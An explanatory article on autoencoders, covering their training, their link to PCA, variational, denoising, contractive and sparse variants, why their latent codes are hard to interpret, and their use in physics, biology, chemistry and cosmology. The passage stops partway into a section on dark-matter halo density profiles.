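# Autoencoders as discoverers of nonlinear features, and why their codes are hard to interpret

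## What is an autoencoder, and what would it mean to understand its code?

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a short list of numbers. A neural network can be thought of as a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable settings, called weights, which are tuned during training. The first half, the encoder, turns the input into the short list. The second half, the decoder, turns the list back into something of the same size and kind as the input. Researchers call the list the latent code and each number in it a latent coordinate. "Latent" means hidden, because these numbers don't appear in the data.

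The input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture. Pictures in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 pixels, so d = 784. The encoder f produces the code z = f(x), a list of k numbers, and the decoder g produces the rebuilt copy r = g(z). The code is more useful than the copy, since the original is already available. MIT's *Representation Learning*, a chapter of course notes, shows MNIST digits with k = 2, so each picture can be plotted as a point on a page. Pictures of the same digit land close together, although the network never received labels for the digits.

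### One step of training

Training reduces the reconstruction error, the difference between the input and its copy. The usual measure adds up the squared differences, number by number:

‖x − g(f(x))‖² = (x₁ − r₁)² + (x₂ − r₂)² + … + (x_d − r_d)²

An autoencoder with two inputs and a one-number code is small enough to compute by hand. Suppose the input is x = (2, 1). The encoder's two weights are both 0.5, so the code is z = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The decoder multiplies this code by its own two weights, 1 and 0.5, and outputs (1.5, 0.75). The output is 0.5 too low in the first coordinate and 0.25 too low in the second, so the squared error is about 0.31.

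Backpropagation then uses calculus to work out how fast the error would change if each weight rose a little. Here, raising any of the four weights lowers the error, at rates of 2.5 and 1.25 for the encoder's weights and 1.5 and 0.75 for the decoder's. Gradient descent therefore raises each weight by a small fraction of its rate. If that fraction is one hundredth, the encoder's weights become 0.525 and 0.5125, and the decoder's become 1.015 and 0.5075. The same input now gives the code 1.5625 and the copy (1.59, 0.79), and the error drops to about 0.21. Real training repeats this many times, usually with a small batch of inputs at each step and often with millions of weights, until the error stops falling.

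The code moved from 1.5 to 1.5625 only because that lowered the error. *An analysis on the use of autoencoders for representation learning* (Charte, Charte and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that the basic objective promotes faithful copies and places no explicit requirements on the codes.

The code therefore has to be restricted in some way. If it were as long as the input, the network could copy every number straight through and reach zero error without learning anything. The common restriction is a bottleneck, a code with fewer numbers than the input (k < d). Even that may not be enough, as Hare points out in *Autoencoders and Self-supervised Learning*, a lecture at the University of Southampton. A network with too many weights could give the first training picture the code 1, the second the code 2 and so on, while the decoder memorised which picture goes with each number. It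 would reproduce the training pictures perfectly, but each code would be an arbitrary label, unrelated to what the picture shows. Such a network would probably fail on pictures outside its training set, so low training error alone is weak evidence that a network has learned a useful code.

### PCA, and what a linear autoencoder shares with it

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard linear method for describing data with fewer numbers. The data can be plotted as a cloud of points, with one axis for each measurement. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud spreads most (has the greatest variance). It then finds the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and continues in the same way. A point's positions along the first k directions make up its code. In a table of body measurements, the first direction would probably be something like overall size,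 because height, arm length and shoe size tend to rise together.

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) shows that PCA is also an encoder followed by a decoder. If the data are shifted so that their average is zero, and the k directions are the columns of a matrix U, then the code is Uᵀx and the copy is UUᵀx. The copy is the point closest to x on a flat k-dimensional sheet, or subspace. No other flat sheet of that dimension gives a smaller total squared error. By Pythagoras's theorem, a point's squared distance from the centre equals its squared distance along the sheet plus its squared distance off it. The data fix the total, so the sheet with the most spread along it also has the least error.

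Suppose an autoencoder's encoder and decoder are both linear, with z = Ax and r = Bz for two matrices A and B. Every copy is a weighted sum of the columns of B, so all copies lie on one flat sheet, and training to the lowest squared error makes that sheet the same one that PCA finds. But squared error does not determine the axes on the sheet. If we replace A with MA and B with BM⁻¹, where M is any invertible k × k matrix, the code changes from z to Mz, but the copy is still BM⁻¹MAx = BAx. Both codes therefore give the same error. PCA arrives at particular axes only because its definition also requires them to be at right angles and in order of decreasing variance.

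Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, trained a linear autoencoder to compress 60,000 MNIST images from 784 numbers each to 16. The columns of the decoder matrix looked nothing like the 16 PCA directions, and the coordinates of the code were correlated, unlike those PCA gives. Taking the singular vectors of the decoder matrix, a standard way to extract perpendicular axes, recovered the PCA directions almost exactly, apart from some reversed signs. Plaut offers this recovery as a hypothesis, after an earlier attempt at a proof turned out to be wrong. It cannot hold for every decoder with the lowest error, since a suitable M would tilt the singular vectors too.

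Extra penalties on the weights can narrow the choice of code. According to *PCAE* (2026), an equal penalty on all squared weights determines the code up to rotation and reflection, and unequal penalties can recover the PCA axes themselves. These schemes do not carry over to nonlinear autoencoders.

### Curved surfaces and factors of variation

A linear decoder is severely limited because all the copies it can produce lie on a flat sheet. With a nonlinear decoder, the possible copies can form a curved surface, called a manifold. The curvature has to come from the decoder. Hare notes that a network with one hidden layer, a nonlinear encoder and a linear decoder still learns only the PCA subspace.

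A surface that bends is useful because images can lie near a curved one. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) explains that most ways of filling in a grid of pixels give meaningless noise, and that pictures of faces take up a tiny part of the possibilities. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) lists it as a general working assumption of the field that data concentrate near regions of much smaller dimension than the space they sit in. For example, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) describes a set of 698 pictures of a sculpted face. Each picture has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, but only the camera direction, which takes two numbers, and the light, which takes one, changed between pictures, so three numbers would identify any picture in the set. The surface these pictures lie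 on curves because turning a head moves the bright patch of the nose to different pixels, and no fixed pattern added to the picture can do that.

Factors of variation are the quantities that varied when the data were produced, such as the camera direction and the light. For ordinary photographs, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives pose, content, the location of objects and lighting as examples. Nobody has a full list of the factors for data collected outside the laboratory, and researchers can only estimate how many dimensions such data have. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites an estimate of 25 to 40 dimensions, far below the number of pixels.

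The single smooth surface is a simplification. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reviews work suggesting that many image collections lie on several disconnected surfaces, roughly one for each class of object and not all of the same dimension. If the input numbers vary independently of one another, the data don't lie on a low-dimensional surface at all.

Even for the sculpture, where three numbers are enough, more than one set of three would work. The code could contain two camera angles and a light direction, or three mixtures of them, provided that the decoder could undo the mixing.

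### The variational autoencoder

The training described so far lets the encoder scatter codes anywhere. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, keeps them near a chosen place. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, q(z|x), instead of one code. Usually this is a bell curve for each coordinate, whose mean μ and standard deviation σ the network computes from the input. The decoder likewise defines a distribution over inputs, p(x|z). The designer also chooses a simple distribution p(z), the prior, in advance, most often a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. Training then makes the following quantity as large as possible:

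E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder gives the true input a high probability. E stands for the average over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution. If the decoder's distribution is a bell curve of constant width around g(z), a common choice for continuous data, then log p(x|z) is the negative squared error, up to constants. The VAE therefore keeps the plain autoencoder's goal, except that the decoder must reconstruct the input from a code with random noise in it.

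KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Subtracting it pulls the encoder's distributions towards the prior. For bell curves it equals ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1) per coordinate. A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has a KL of zero, but it also carries no information about the input. Moving the mean to 2 raises the KL to 2, and keeping the mean at 0 but narrowing σ to 0.1 raises it to about 1.8. Codes far from the centre and very precise codes both have a large KL, so training tends to make codes precise only where the improvement in the copy outweighs the increase in KL.

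*Generative Models* (2026) explains that without this second term, the network may in effect ignore the randomness, behave almost like a classical autoencoder, and overfit as a result. Including the term slightly increases the reconstruction error on the training data, but codes drawn at random from the prior should then decode into plausible new examples. The prior controls where codes lie and how widely they spread, but it contains no information about pose, light or anything else that a coordinate might represent.

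### Three senses of "opaque"

Suppose training has gone well and the autoencoder makes good copies, even of new data. A researcher looks at the code for one face and finds the numbers 0.8, −1.3 and 0.2. People who call such a code opaque can mean quite different things.

The mildest complaint is that the code is *unnamed*, meaning that nobody knows what each coordinate stands for. It is like a fuse box with blank labels, where each switch controls one circuit and someone can easily label them by flipping one at a time. The equivalent for an autoencoder is a latent traversal, which means changing one coordinate, holding the others fixed and watching how the decoder's output changes. If only the hair colour changes, the coordinate can be labelled "hair colour". Charte and colleagues describe this ideal for face pictures, with one feature for hair colour and another for nose size.

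A code is *arbitrary* when an equally good code would use other coordinates. Suppose two surveyors map the same town, one with a grid that runs north to south and the other with a grid turned by thirty degrees. Both can give the position of every house, and studying the houses cannot tell us which grid is right. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) gives an example with faces. It starts from an ideal code whose coordinates are the angle of the face a, the brightness of the skin s and the length of the hair h. A rotation of the code turns the first coordinate into 0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h and mixes the other two in a similar way. The rotated code allows equally good copies, because the decoder can rotate it back, but none of its coordinates has a recognisable meaning. A traversal of one coordinate therefore changes angle, skin and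 hair all at once. The problem is the choice of axes, which only some further assumption or information can settle.

The third complaint is that a code can be *intractable*, meaning that its encoder and decoder are too complicated to follow. A forecast of 14 °C has a clear meaning and an agreed scale, but no one could trace by hand the arithmetic that produced it. Size alone makes the calculation hard to follow. In a second experiment, Plaut compressed bird photographs of 196,608 numbers each into 36 numbers, which takes about seven million encoder weights even in a purely linear network. In a linear network, the weights behind each coordinate can still be viewed as a picture. With several nonlinear layers between the input and the code, no single picture sums up what a coordinate responds to. Charte and colleagues count most deep learning methods as black boxes for reasons of this kind,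 and mention one attempted remedy that restricts each unit of the network to logical AND and OR operations.

The complaints can occur separately. PCA gives a code that is easy to compute and, as long as no two principal directions have equal variance, determined by the data up to sign. But the fifth principal component of a set of faces may not correspond to anything we have a word for. Conversely, a coordinate may accurately track the angle of the face, and everyone may agree on its name, even though no one understands how the encoder computes it from the pixels.

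## How does an autoencoder find features that linear methods miss?

A circle is about the simplest shape that PCA cannot compress. Each point has two coordinates, but one number, the angle, is enough to locate it. The angle is a nonlinear feature because no weighted sum of the coordinates gives it. Kramer (1991), in *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis Using Autoassociative Neural Networks*, showed that an autoencoder could find this feature from the coordinates alone, and worked out which layers the network needs.

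### Kramer's circle

Kramer drew 100 random angles θ and computed two numbers from each, y₁ = 0.8 sin θ and y₂ = 0.8 cos θ. Each method then compressed the pair into one number and reconstructed the pair from it. Every point lies 0.8 from the centre, so guessing the centre each time would give a total squared error of 100 × 0.8² = 64. PCA reduced this error to 27.8. It moves every point onto a straight line through the circle, which loses the point's position perpendicular to that line.

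Kramer first tried a neural network with only one layer between input and output, the code itself. This layer passed its weighted sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is nearly straight in the middle and levels off at both ends. The error was 26.4, hardly better than PCA's. Kramer then added a layer of sigmoid nodes on each side of the code. The error fell to 10.5 with two nodes in each added layer, 1.35 with three and 0.348 with four. With four nodes, a typical copy was about 0.06 away from its original, compared with 0.53 for PCA. Increasing the number to ten reduced the error only to 0.302.

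Kramer also plotted the four-node network's code against the polar angle. The code kept moving in one direction as the point travelled round the circle, apart from the break that any continuous one-number code must have somewhere. Its rate of change varied, so the code represented the angle on an uneven scale.

### Why both halves need a nonlinear layer

Without an added layer, the encoder can only compute t = σ(w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + b), where σ is the sigmoid. If w₂ is zero, the code depends only on y₁. The points (0.48, 0.64) and (0.48, −0.64), both on the circle, then get the same code, so no decoder can reconstruct both. Other weights only change which pairs of points share a code. The sigmoid does not help, because it maps equal sums to equal codes.

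The decoder has a similar problem. Suppose the encoder were perfect and the code t were the angle itself. A decoder without an added layer would output r₁ = σ(at + b), which only rises or only falls as t increases. But y₁ = 0.8 sin θ rises, falls and rises again as θ goes once round the circle. To follow it, the decoder has to combine several S-curves. For example, σ(t − 1) − σ(t − 3) rises around t = 1 and falls around t = 3. Each node in the added layer produces one S-curve, and the output weights combine them. Kramer cites a theorem by George Cybenko that one layer of sigmoid nodes, if it is large enough, can approximate any continuous function as closely as required. The encoder and the decoder each need one such layer, so with the code layer, which may be linear, the network has three hidden layers.

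*Understanding Autoencoders with Information Theoretic Concepts* (Yu and Príncipe, 2018) describes this in terms of PCA. Like PCA, a linear code layer takes weighted sums, but of the hidden nodes' outputs rather than the raw measurements. Training changes what those nodes compute, so the network does something like PCA in a space that it reshapes as it learns. Early in training, when the weights are small, the nodes' S-curves are nearly straight and this space hardly differs from the original one.

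Kramer concluded that networks without the added layers are often no better than PCA, but *Nonlinear autoassociation is not equivalent to PCA* (2000) argues that it is a misconception to treat all such networks as equivalent to linear methods. A network with nonlinear hidden nodes can have low reconstruction error in several separate regions, so it can recognise a class of objects made up of several clusters. A linear autoencoder has at most one such region.

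### Two hidden causes in a chemical reactor

Kramer's second example, a simulated reactor that turns a raw material into a product and three by-products, was closer to the data that engineers meet. Kramer simulated 25 batches, varying only the starting temperature and the amount of an impurity that speeds up two of the unwanted reactions. Recording five concentrations at 20 moments gave 100 measurements per batch.

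With a two-number code, PCA had a squared error of 25.7, and an autoencoder with six nodes in each added layer had an error of 1.32. These errors come from the 25 batches used to train the network, which had 1,338 adjustable weights to fit 2,500 measurements, so the network would probably do worse on new batches. Kramer allowed for this with a standard formula that raises the error according to the number of weights. This reduces the autoencoder's advantage over PCA from about nineteenfold to about sevenfold.

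Plotting the 25 batches by their two code numbers reproduced the layout of the hidden causes. Hot batches with a lot of impurity were in one quarter of the plot, cool batches with little impurity were in another, and batches with similar conditions were close together. But the plot was rotated relative to the true axes, so each learned feature was a mixture of temperature and impurity. An engineer could use the plot to see that today's batch resembles an earlier bad one, but couldn't read the temperature off either axis.

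Mixed features can still be useful. Kramer considers a second network, with h hidden nodes, that predicts the quality of the product. It would need 102h + 1 weights if its inputs were the 100 measurements, but only 4h + 1 if they were the two features. With 25 batches to learn from, only the smaller network is realistic.

Kramer chose the length of the code by hand, but DeMers and Cottrell (1992), in *Non-Linear Dimensionality Reduction*, determined it during training. They started with too many code numbers and penalised how much one of them varied across the data. If that number became almost constant while the copies stayed good, they removed it, because the others evidently held all the information the decoder needed. For points along a helix, a corkscrew-shaped curve, this method reduced the code to one number, whereas PCA needs three. For 160 photographs of faces, which they first reduced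 to 50 principal components, it produced a code of five numbers, from which a separate network could identify the person in 95% of the test pictures. DeMers and Cottrell could not determine whether the individual numbers meant anything.

### Deep autoencoders and the pretraining problem

Researchers had believed since the 1980s that autoencoders with many more layers would work well, but could not train them. Backpropagation finds the effect of an early weight by multiplying the effects of all the layers after it. If the starting weights are small, this product shrinks towards zero and the early layers barely learn. If the starting weights are large, training tends to get stuck at a poor solution. In *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006) avoided this problem by first training the layers one at a time, a step called pretraining.

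They treated each pair of neighbouring layers as a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small network in which pixels and "feature detectors" switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights between them. A training image turns some detectors on, and those detectors then generate an image of their own. The weight between pixel i and detector j changes by

Δw = ε(how often both are on for real images − how often both are on for generated ones)

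where ε is a small step size. This continues until the generated images resemble the real ones. The detectors' outputs then serve as the data for the next pair of layers. Once the stack is complete, a mirror image of it becomes the decoder, and ordinary backpropagation adjusts the whole network.

One test used pictures of curves, each drawn through three random points, so the six coordinates of those points describe the curve completely. Without pretraining, a network that narrowed from 784 pixels to 6 numbers in six steps produced the average training picture for every input, however long it trained. With pretraining, it copied the pictures almost perfectly. A network with only one layer between the pixels and the code could learn without pretraining, though more slowly than with it.

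The average squared errors per image were as follows, with the length of each code in brackets:

| Images | Autoencoder | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Curves | 1.44 (6 numbers) | 5.90 (18 numbers) |
| Handwritten digits | 3.00 (30 numbers) | 13.87 (30 numbers) |
| Patches of faces | 126 (30 numbers) | 135 (30 numbers) |

The gain on faces is only about 7%. Hinton and Salakhutdinov argue that squared pixel error understates it, because the autoencoder recovers more of the fine detail that people notice. This is plausible, since a sharp edge one pixel out of place can produce more squared error than a blur. But they only show example pictures and don't measure how people judged them. The data may also have limited the gain, since all the training patches came from photographs of 30 people and the test patches showed ten others.

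"Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks" also tested an autoencoder on 804,414 newswire stories. Each story was represented by 2,000 numbers recording how often the most common word stems appeared in it, and the autoencoder compressed these to ten. A search started with one story's code and retrieved the stories whose codes pointed in the most similar direction. These stories shared the first story's topic more often than those retrieved by latent semantic analysis, a standard search method based on PCA. The network was trained without topic labels, so it had learned something about subject matter from word counts alone.

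In 2010, Martens showed in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* that the same networks could learn without this pretraining, from random starting weights, if the training method took account of how the error's slope changes as well as the slope itself. On the curves, the new method had a test error of 0.20, compared with 0.82 for a longer rerun of the pretraining method. The two methods did about equally well on digits and faces. Pretraining still helped on digits, where it lowered the new method's error from 2.55 to 2.28.

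Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013) then simplified training further in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*. They gave each node only a few non-zero starting weights, so that the signals neither faded nor saturated. They also used momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one and so speeds up training in directions where the error keeps falling. With carefully tuned momentum, the error on faces fell from 36.4 to 7.7. These errors were measured on the training images, so they can't be compared with those in the table, but they show that training was no longer the obstacle. Sutskever and colleagues conclude that earlier attempts had probably failed because of badly chosen starting weights.

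### How to stop a wide code from copying

All these networks rely on a bottleneck. A code can also be as long as the input or longer, provided that something else prevents plain copying. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, do this by damaging the input. The denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted version x̃ and has to reproduce the clean original x, so its loss is the average over random corruptions of

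‖x − g(f(x̃))‖²

Copying the corrupted input no longer works, because it would reproduce the corruption. If we add small random nudges to the points on Kramer's circle, most points end up slightly inside or outside it, and the best guess at the original is a nearby point on the circle. To make that guess, the network has to learn where the circle is. The code must keep the angle but can leave out the distance from the centre. Bengio and colleagues describe this more generally, saying that the reconstruction is a point near the corrupted input where data are more common.

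Vincent and colleagues tested how learning to remove noise changes an autoencoder's features. They trained networks with 200 code numbers on 12 × 12 pixel patches of nature photographs, then displayed the encoder's weights for each code number as a small picture of what it responds to. The plain autoencoder's pictures looked random. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, produced at best some detectors of small blobs, whatever its strength. With enough random noise added to every pixel, the network instead learned to detect edges at particular positions and angles, much like cells in the first visual area of the brain. On handwritten digits, more noise led to larger features, such as strokes and loops, because a badly damaged pixel can only be restored using evidence from further away.

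The contractive autoencoder leaves the input alone and penalises the encoder for being sensitive to it. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, use the loss

‖x − g(f(x))‖² + λ Σ (∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ)²

Each term in the sum measures how fast code number j changes when input number i changes a little, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On its own, the penalty would make the code constant, but the reconstruction error prevents that because the decoder needs different codes for different training examples. On the circle, the code would still have to change as a point moves round, but not as it moves in or out. The method therefore favours features that respond to the ways the data vary and ignore other changes. It also tends to push code numbers to the flat ends of the sigmoid, where they are close to fully on or fully off. On MNIST, this was true of 86% of them for a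 typical digit, compared with 50% in a plain autoencoder.

Denoising and contraction are closely related. With very small random noise, the denoising loss approximately penalises the sensitivity of the reconstruction to the input, whereas Rifai and colleagues penalise the sensitivity of the code. They prefer their version because the decoder is usually thrown away after training. In their comparison, each encoder became the first layer of a digit classifier, which was then trained further with labels. Its error rate on MNIST was 1.78% when the encoder came from a plain autoencoder, 1.18% from a denoising one with random noise on every pixel, and 1.14% from a contractive one. The gap between the last two is four digits in 10,000, too small to settle which method is better. A low error rate also doesn't mean that a person could read the code, because the classifier can combine the code's values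 in ways that are hard to follow.

*Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) uses one formula to describe several autoencoder variants, including those with weight decay. The formula adds reconstruction error to a term that makes the network less sensitive to small changes.

Sparsity is a third way to restrict a wide code. A common form of the loss is

‖x − g(f(x))‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_k|)

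The added term penalises every non-zero number in the code, so the network describes each input with only a few of them. This favours features that are absent from most inputs but important in some, like a particular stroke in a digit. Vincent and colleagues suggest that such codes may be easier to interpret, because changing one aspect of the input tends to alter every number in a short, dense code but may alter only a few in a sparse one. Sparse autoencoders for AI models rely on the same idea.

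Masking hides part of the input and asks the network to fill it in. Vincent and colleagues include it as a type of noise that sets a random selection of pixels to zero. In one version, they count the error only on the hidden pixels:

Σ (xⱼ − rⱼ)², summed over the hidden positions j, with r = g(f(x̃))

The network isn't rewarded for copying the visible parts of an input, so it has to learn how the parts depend on each other. What it learns depends heavily on how much is hidden. If every pixel had an exact duplicate and only one pixel were missing, the network could copy the duplicate and learn nothing else. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly identical, so present-day masked autoencoders hide large blocks that cover most of the picture. To fill in a missing block, the network needs features at the scale of objects and their parts.

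### Where autoencoders are used now

Autoencoders are no longer the default way to learn general-purpose features from unlabelled data. Language models learn by predicting the next word. Many image models learn to give similar codes to two altered versions of the same picture, without reconstructing either. Masked autoencoders are the main exception, but their features come more from filling in missing parts of the input than from compressing it.

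Plain and denoising autoencoders are still used where the reconstruction, its error or the short code is useful in itself. Many image generators work on an autoencoder's codes because these are much smaller than the images. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) recommends denoising autoencoders for cleaning up images, learning features and detecting anomalies. For anomaly detection, the network is trained only on normal data. It then tends to reconstruct unusual data badly, so a large error flags a measurement worth checking.

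## What have autoencoders found in different sciences?

Kramer could tell that the reactor codes reflected temperature and impurity because the simulation had varied only those two. Scientists who train autoencoders on their own data hope to learn something less predictable, and they have had three kinds of result. In a *recovery*, the code contains a quantity that science already knows. In a *compression*, the code is short and works well, but some or all of its coordinates have no name. In a *discovery*, the code leads to a new scientific claim that other evidence, such as an experiment or a different kind of data, later confirms. A project can produce more than one kind of result.

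In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish between verifying and discovering. Someone who suspects that a network has learned about temperature can plot its coordinates against temperature. This is usually easy, but it requires someone to have guessed the right concept first.

### Textbook quantities from simulated experiments

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018), Iten, Metger and colleagues built a network called SciNet to see whether it would arrive at the quantities physicists use. It differs from an ordinary autoencoder only in that the decoder receives a question along with the code and has to output the answer, so the code needs to contain only the information needed to answer the questions. An autoencoder is the special case in which the question never changes and the answer is the input.

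One set of questions concerned a pendulum whose swings die away. SciNet received 50 positions from the first five seconds and had to predict the position at some time t within ten seconds. With the mass and the starting amplitude both set to 1, the position is

x(t) = e^(−bt/2) cos(ωt), where ω = √(κ − b²/4)

Only the damping b and the spring constant κ varied between pendulums. SciNet's code had three coordinates, and after training its typical error was below 2% of the starting amplitude. Iten and colleagues plotted each coordinate against b and κ. One varied almost linearly with b and barely changed with κ, another did the reverse, and the third stayed nearly constant. Separating b from κ was easier because the simulation varied them independently and the training penalised the code for departing from a prior with independent coordinates, as in a VAE.

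The full set of examples was as follows:

| Simulated system | Numbers in | Code numbers used | What the code contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped pendulum | 50 | 2 of 3 | Damping and spring constant |
| Collision of two particles | 30 | 1 | Total angular momentum |
| One qubit | 10 | 2 | Enough to predict any measurement |
| Two qubits | 30 | 6 | Enough to predict any measurement |
| Sun and Mars seen from Earth | 2 | 2 | Mixtures of two angles seen from the Sun |

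In the collision, a free particle hits another particle at the end of a rotating rod. SciNet is given data on both particles before the collision but only on the free one afterwards, and has to predict where the rod's end will be. If the masses and the rod's length are all 1, the total angular momentum is J = ω − v, where ω is now the rod's rate of rotation and v is the free particle's velocity along the line in which the rod's end is moving. Collisions don't change J, so the new rate of rotation is ω′ = J + v′, where v′ is the free particle's new velocity along that line. The question contains enough information to work out v′, so the code only has to carry J. SciNet's single coordinate did follow J. Iten and colleagues take this as a sign that conservation laws emerge naturally from compression, but they had also chosen a one-number code and a question that left out only J.

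In an astronomical example, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for later weeks. Iten and colleagues required each number in the code to change by a constant amount every week. The direction of Mars from Earth doesn't change steadily, because Mars periodically appears to move backwards against the stars. Seen from the Sun, however, Earth and Mars advance steadily in the simulation, by about 6.9 and 3.7 degrees a week respectively. SciNet's code contained these Sun-centred angles, although the training data included only angles measured from Earth.

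The comparison with Copernicus has limits. The simulation used circular orbits, whereas real orbits are ellipses and the planets speed up and slow down. People also chose the requirement of equal weekly steps, which greatly narrowed the coordinates SciNet could learn. It didn't determine them completely, because if two angles each grow by a constant amount, any weighted sum of them does too. SciNet's coordinates were weighted sums of the two angles.

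### Counting variables without knowing what they are

For the qubits, SciNet found only how many numbers are needed to describe their state. A qubit is the basic unit of quantum information, and quantum theory describes the state of n qubits with 2 × 2ⁿ − 2 independent numbers. Iten and colleagues trained networks with codes of different lengths, and the prediction error dropped as the code grew to two numbers for one qubit and six for two, as the theory predicts. When the input measurements left out part of the state, the error stayed high however long the code was, so the method could also detect incomplete measurements.

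Iten and colleagues prove that data with n degrees of freedom need a code of at least n numbers if the decoder is smooth. Without that condition, one number would be enough in principle. For example, alternating the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 packs both into 0.1324. A decoder could unpack them, but tiny changes in the code would make the output jump.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, applied the same idea to videos of real objects. Their program first learned to encode frames using more numbers than necessary and to predict later frames from that code. It then estimated how many dimensions the codes occupied, and a second autoencoder compressed them to about that many numbers. These numbers are candidates for the system's state variables, the quantities that together determine what it does next.

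A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, has four state variables: the angle of each arm and the speed at which each angle changes. The program estimated that there were 4.7 (Columbia Engineering, 2022). The estimate can be fractional because the method infers the dimension from the distances between neighbouring codes. Although the nearest whole number is five, the team considered 4.7 close enough to four and examined a code with four variables.

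That code predicted the pendulum's motion well. Two of its coordinates corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms, but the team could not explain the other two. They tried velocities, kinetic and potential energy, and various combinations, but Boyuan Chen, who led the work, reported that "nothing seemed to match perfectly". The code probably does contain information about the arms' velocities, since angles alone cannot predict the motion. A pendulum passing through its lowest point may be swinging left or right. The two unexplained coordinates may each mix angles and velocities in a complicated way, in which case comparing them with one familiar quantity at a time would fail. Each time the team restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but the variables themselves were different.

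The program also analysed systems for which there is no accepted number of variables. It estimated 8 for an inflatable "air dancer", 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire. These estimates are harder to trust than the pendulum's because they can't be checked, and even the pendulum's was off by 0.7. They may still be useful as a rough measure of how complicated each system is.

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, are more optimistic about short codes. They count the autoencoder among the most important tools for explainable AI, and argue that a low-dimensional code gives a meaningful and interpretable description even when the network is complicated. Their example is a simple pendulum, whose code consists of its angle and speed. The double pendulum is a counterexample, at least if "interpretable" means that someone can say what each coordinate stands for. Vinuesa and colleagues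 also warn that in engineering, compressed codes can hide the physical mechanism behind a successful design.

Later work on videos has tried to make the variables easier to use. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) requires the code to change smoothly as the system moves. It then trains another network to predict how fast and in what direction the code will change from any given value. A researcher could use this network to look for states where the system would stay at rest, even without names for the coordinates. Other researchers limit the decoder to simple equations, which gives the code a readable form from the start.

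### Cells and molecules

Biologists and chemists can often use a code without knowing what its individual coordinates mean. A well-known example is scVI, a variational autoencoder for single-cell data that Romain Lopez and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its input is the number of RNA molecules detected from each of thousands of genes in a cell, and its code is usually ten numbers long. Many of the input counts are zero, partly because the experiment misses molecules that are present, so the decoder outputs a probability distribution over counts for each gene. The decoder also receives a label for the batch, meaning the laboratory run that the cell came from, so the code can leave out differences between runs and mainly represent differences between cells.

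Biologists rarely try to interpret these ten numbers individually. They group cells whose codes lie close together and look at which genes are active in each group. If the genes are typical of T cells, for example, they label the group as T cells. These labels therefore apply to regions of the code, and they can be useful and well tested even though none of the ten axes has a specific meaning. In later versions, researchers tie parts of the decoder to known sets of genes to try to name the axes as well.

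Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues used a VAE to design molecules, also in 2018. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text, such as CCO for ethanol. For drug-like molecules, the encoder turned this text into 196 numbers and the decoder turned the numbers back into text. The advantage of the code is that it can change gradually, whereas text can only change by whole characters, and a single wrong character may leave text that doesn't describe a molecule.

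The team trained another network to predict chemical properties from the code. They could then start from one molecule's code, change it in directions that improved the predicted property, and decode the result as a new candidate. This search worked whether or not any of the 196 numbers had a chemical meaning. However, many codes decoded into invalid text. Later molecular autoencoders dealt with this by assembling each molecule from chemical fragments that fit together.

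Cosmologists use some codes in the same way. *Variational autoencoder for generating realistic N-body simulations for dark matter halos* (2025) compresses pictures of how matter is spread through a simulated universe. As a test, it decoded 24 slightly different codes for the same physical configuration and measured how strongly the matter clumped at each scale. The codes formed one continuous cloud, and the paper concludes that the decoded pictures were realistic variants of the same structure. This supports using the code to generate new examples, but doesn't show what any coordinate represents.

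### The growth of dark-matter halos

A series of studies on dark matter went further in explaining its codes. Dark matter is invisible, but its gravity gathers it into clumps called halos, and galaxies form at their centres. Astronomers describe a halo by its density profile ρ(r), the average density at distance r from the centre. The most widely used formula, the Navarro–Frenk–White profile, is

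ρ(r) = ρₛ / [(r/rₛ)(1 + r/rₛ)²]

The numbers ρₛ and rₛ differ from halo to halo. The formula closely fits simulated halos out to their usual boundary, the radius within which the average density is 200 times that of the universe. It fails further out, where matter is still falling in, and nobody has derived it from first principles.

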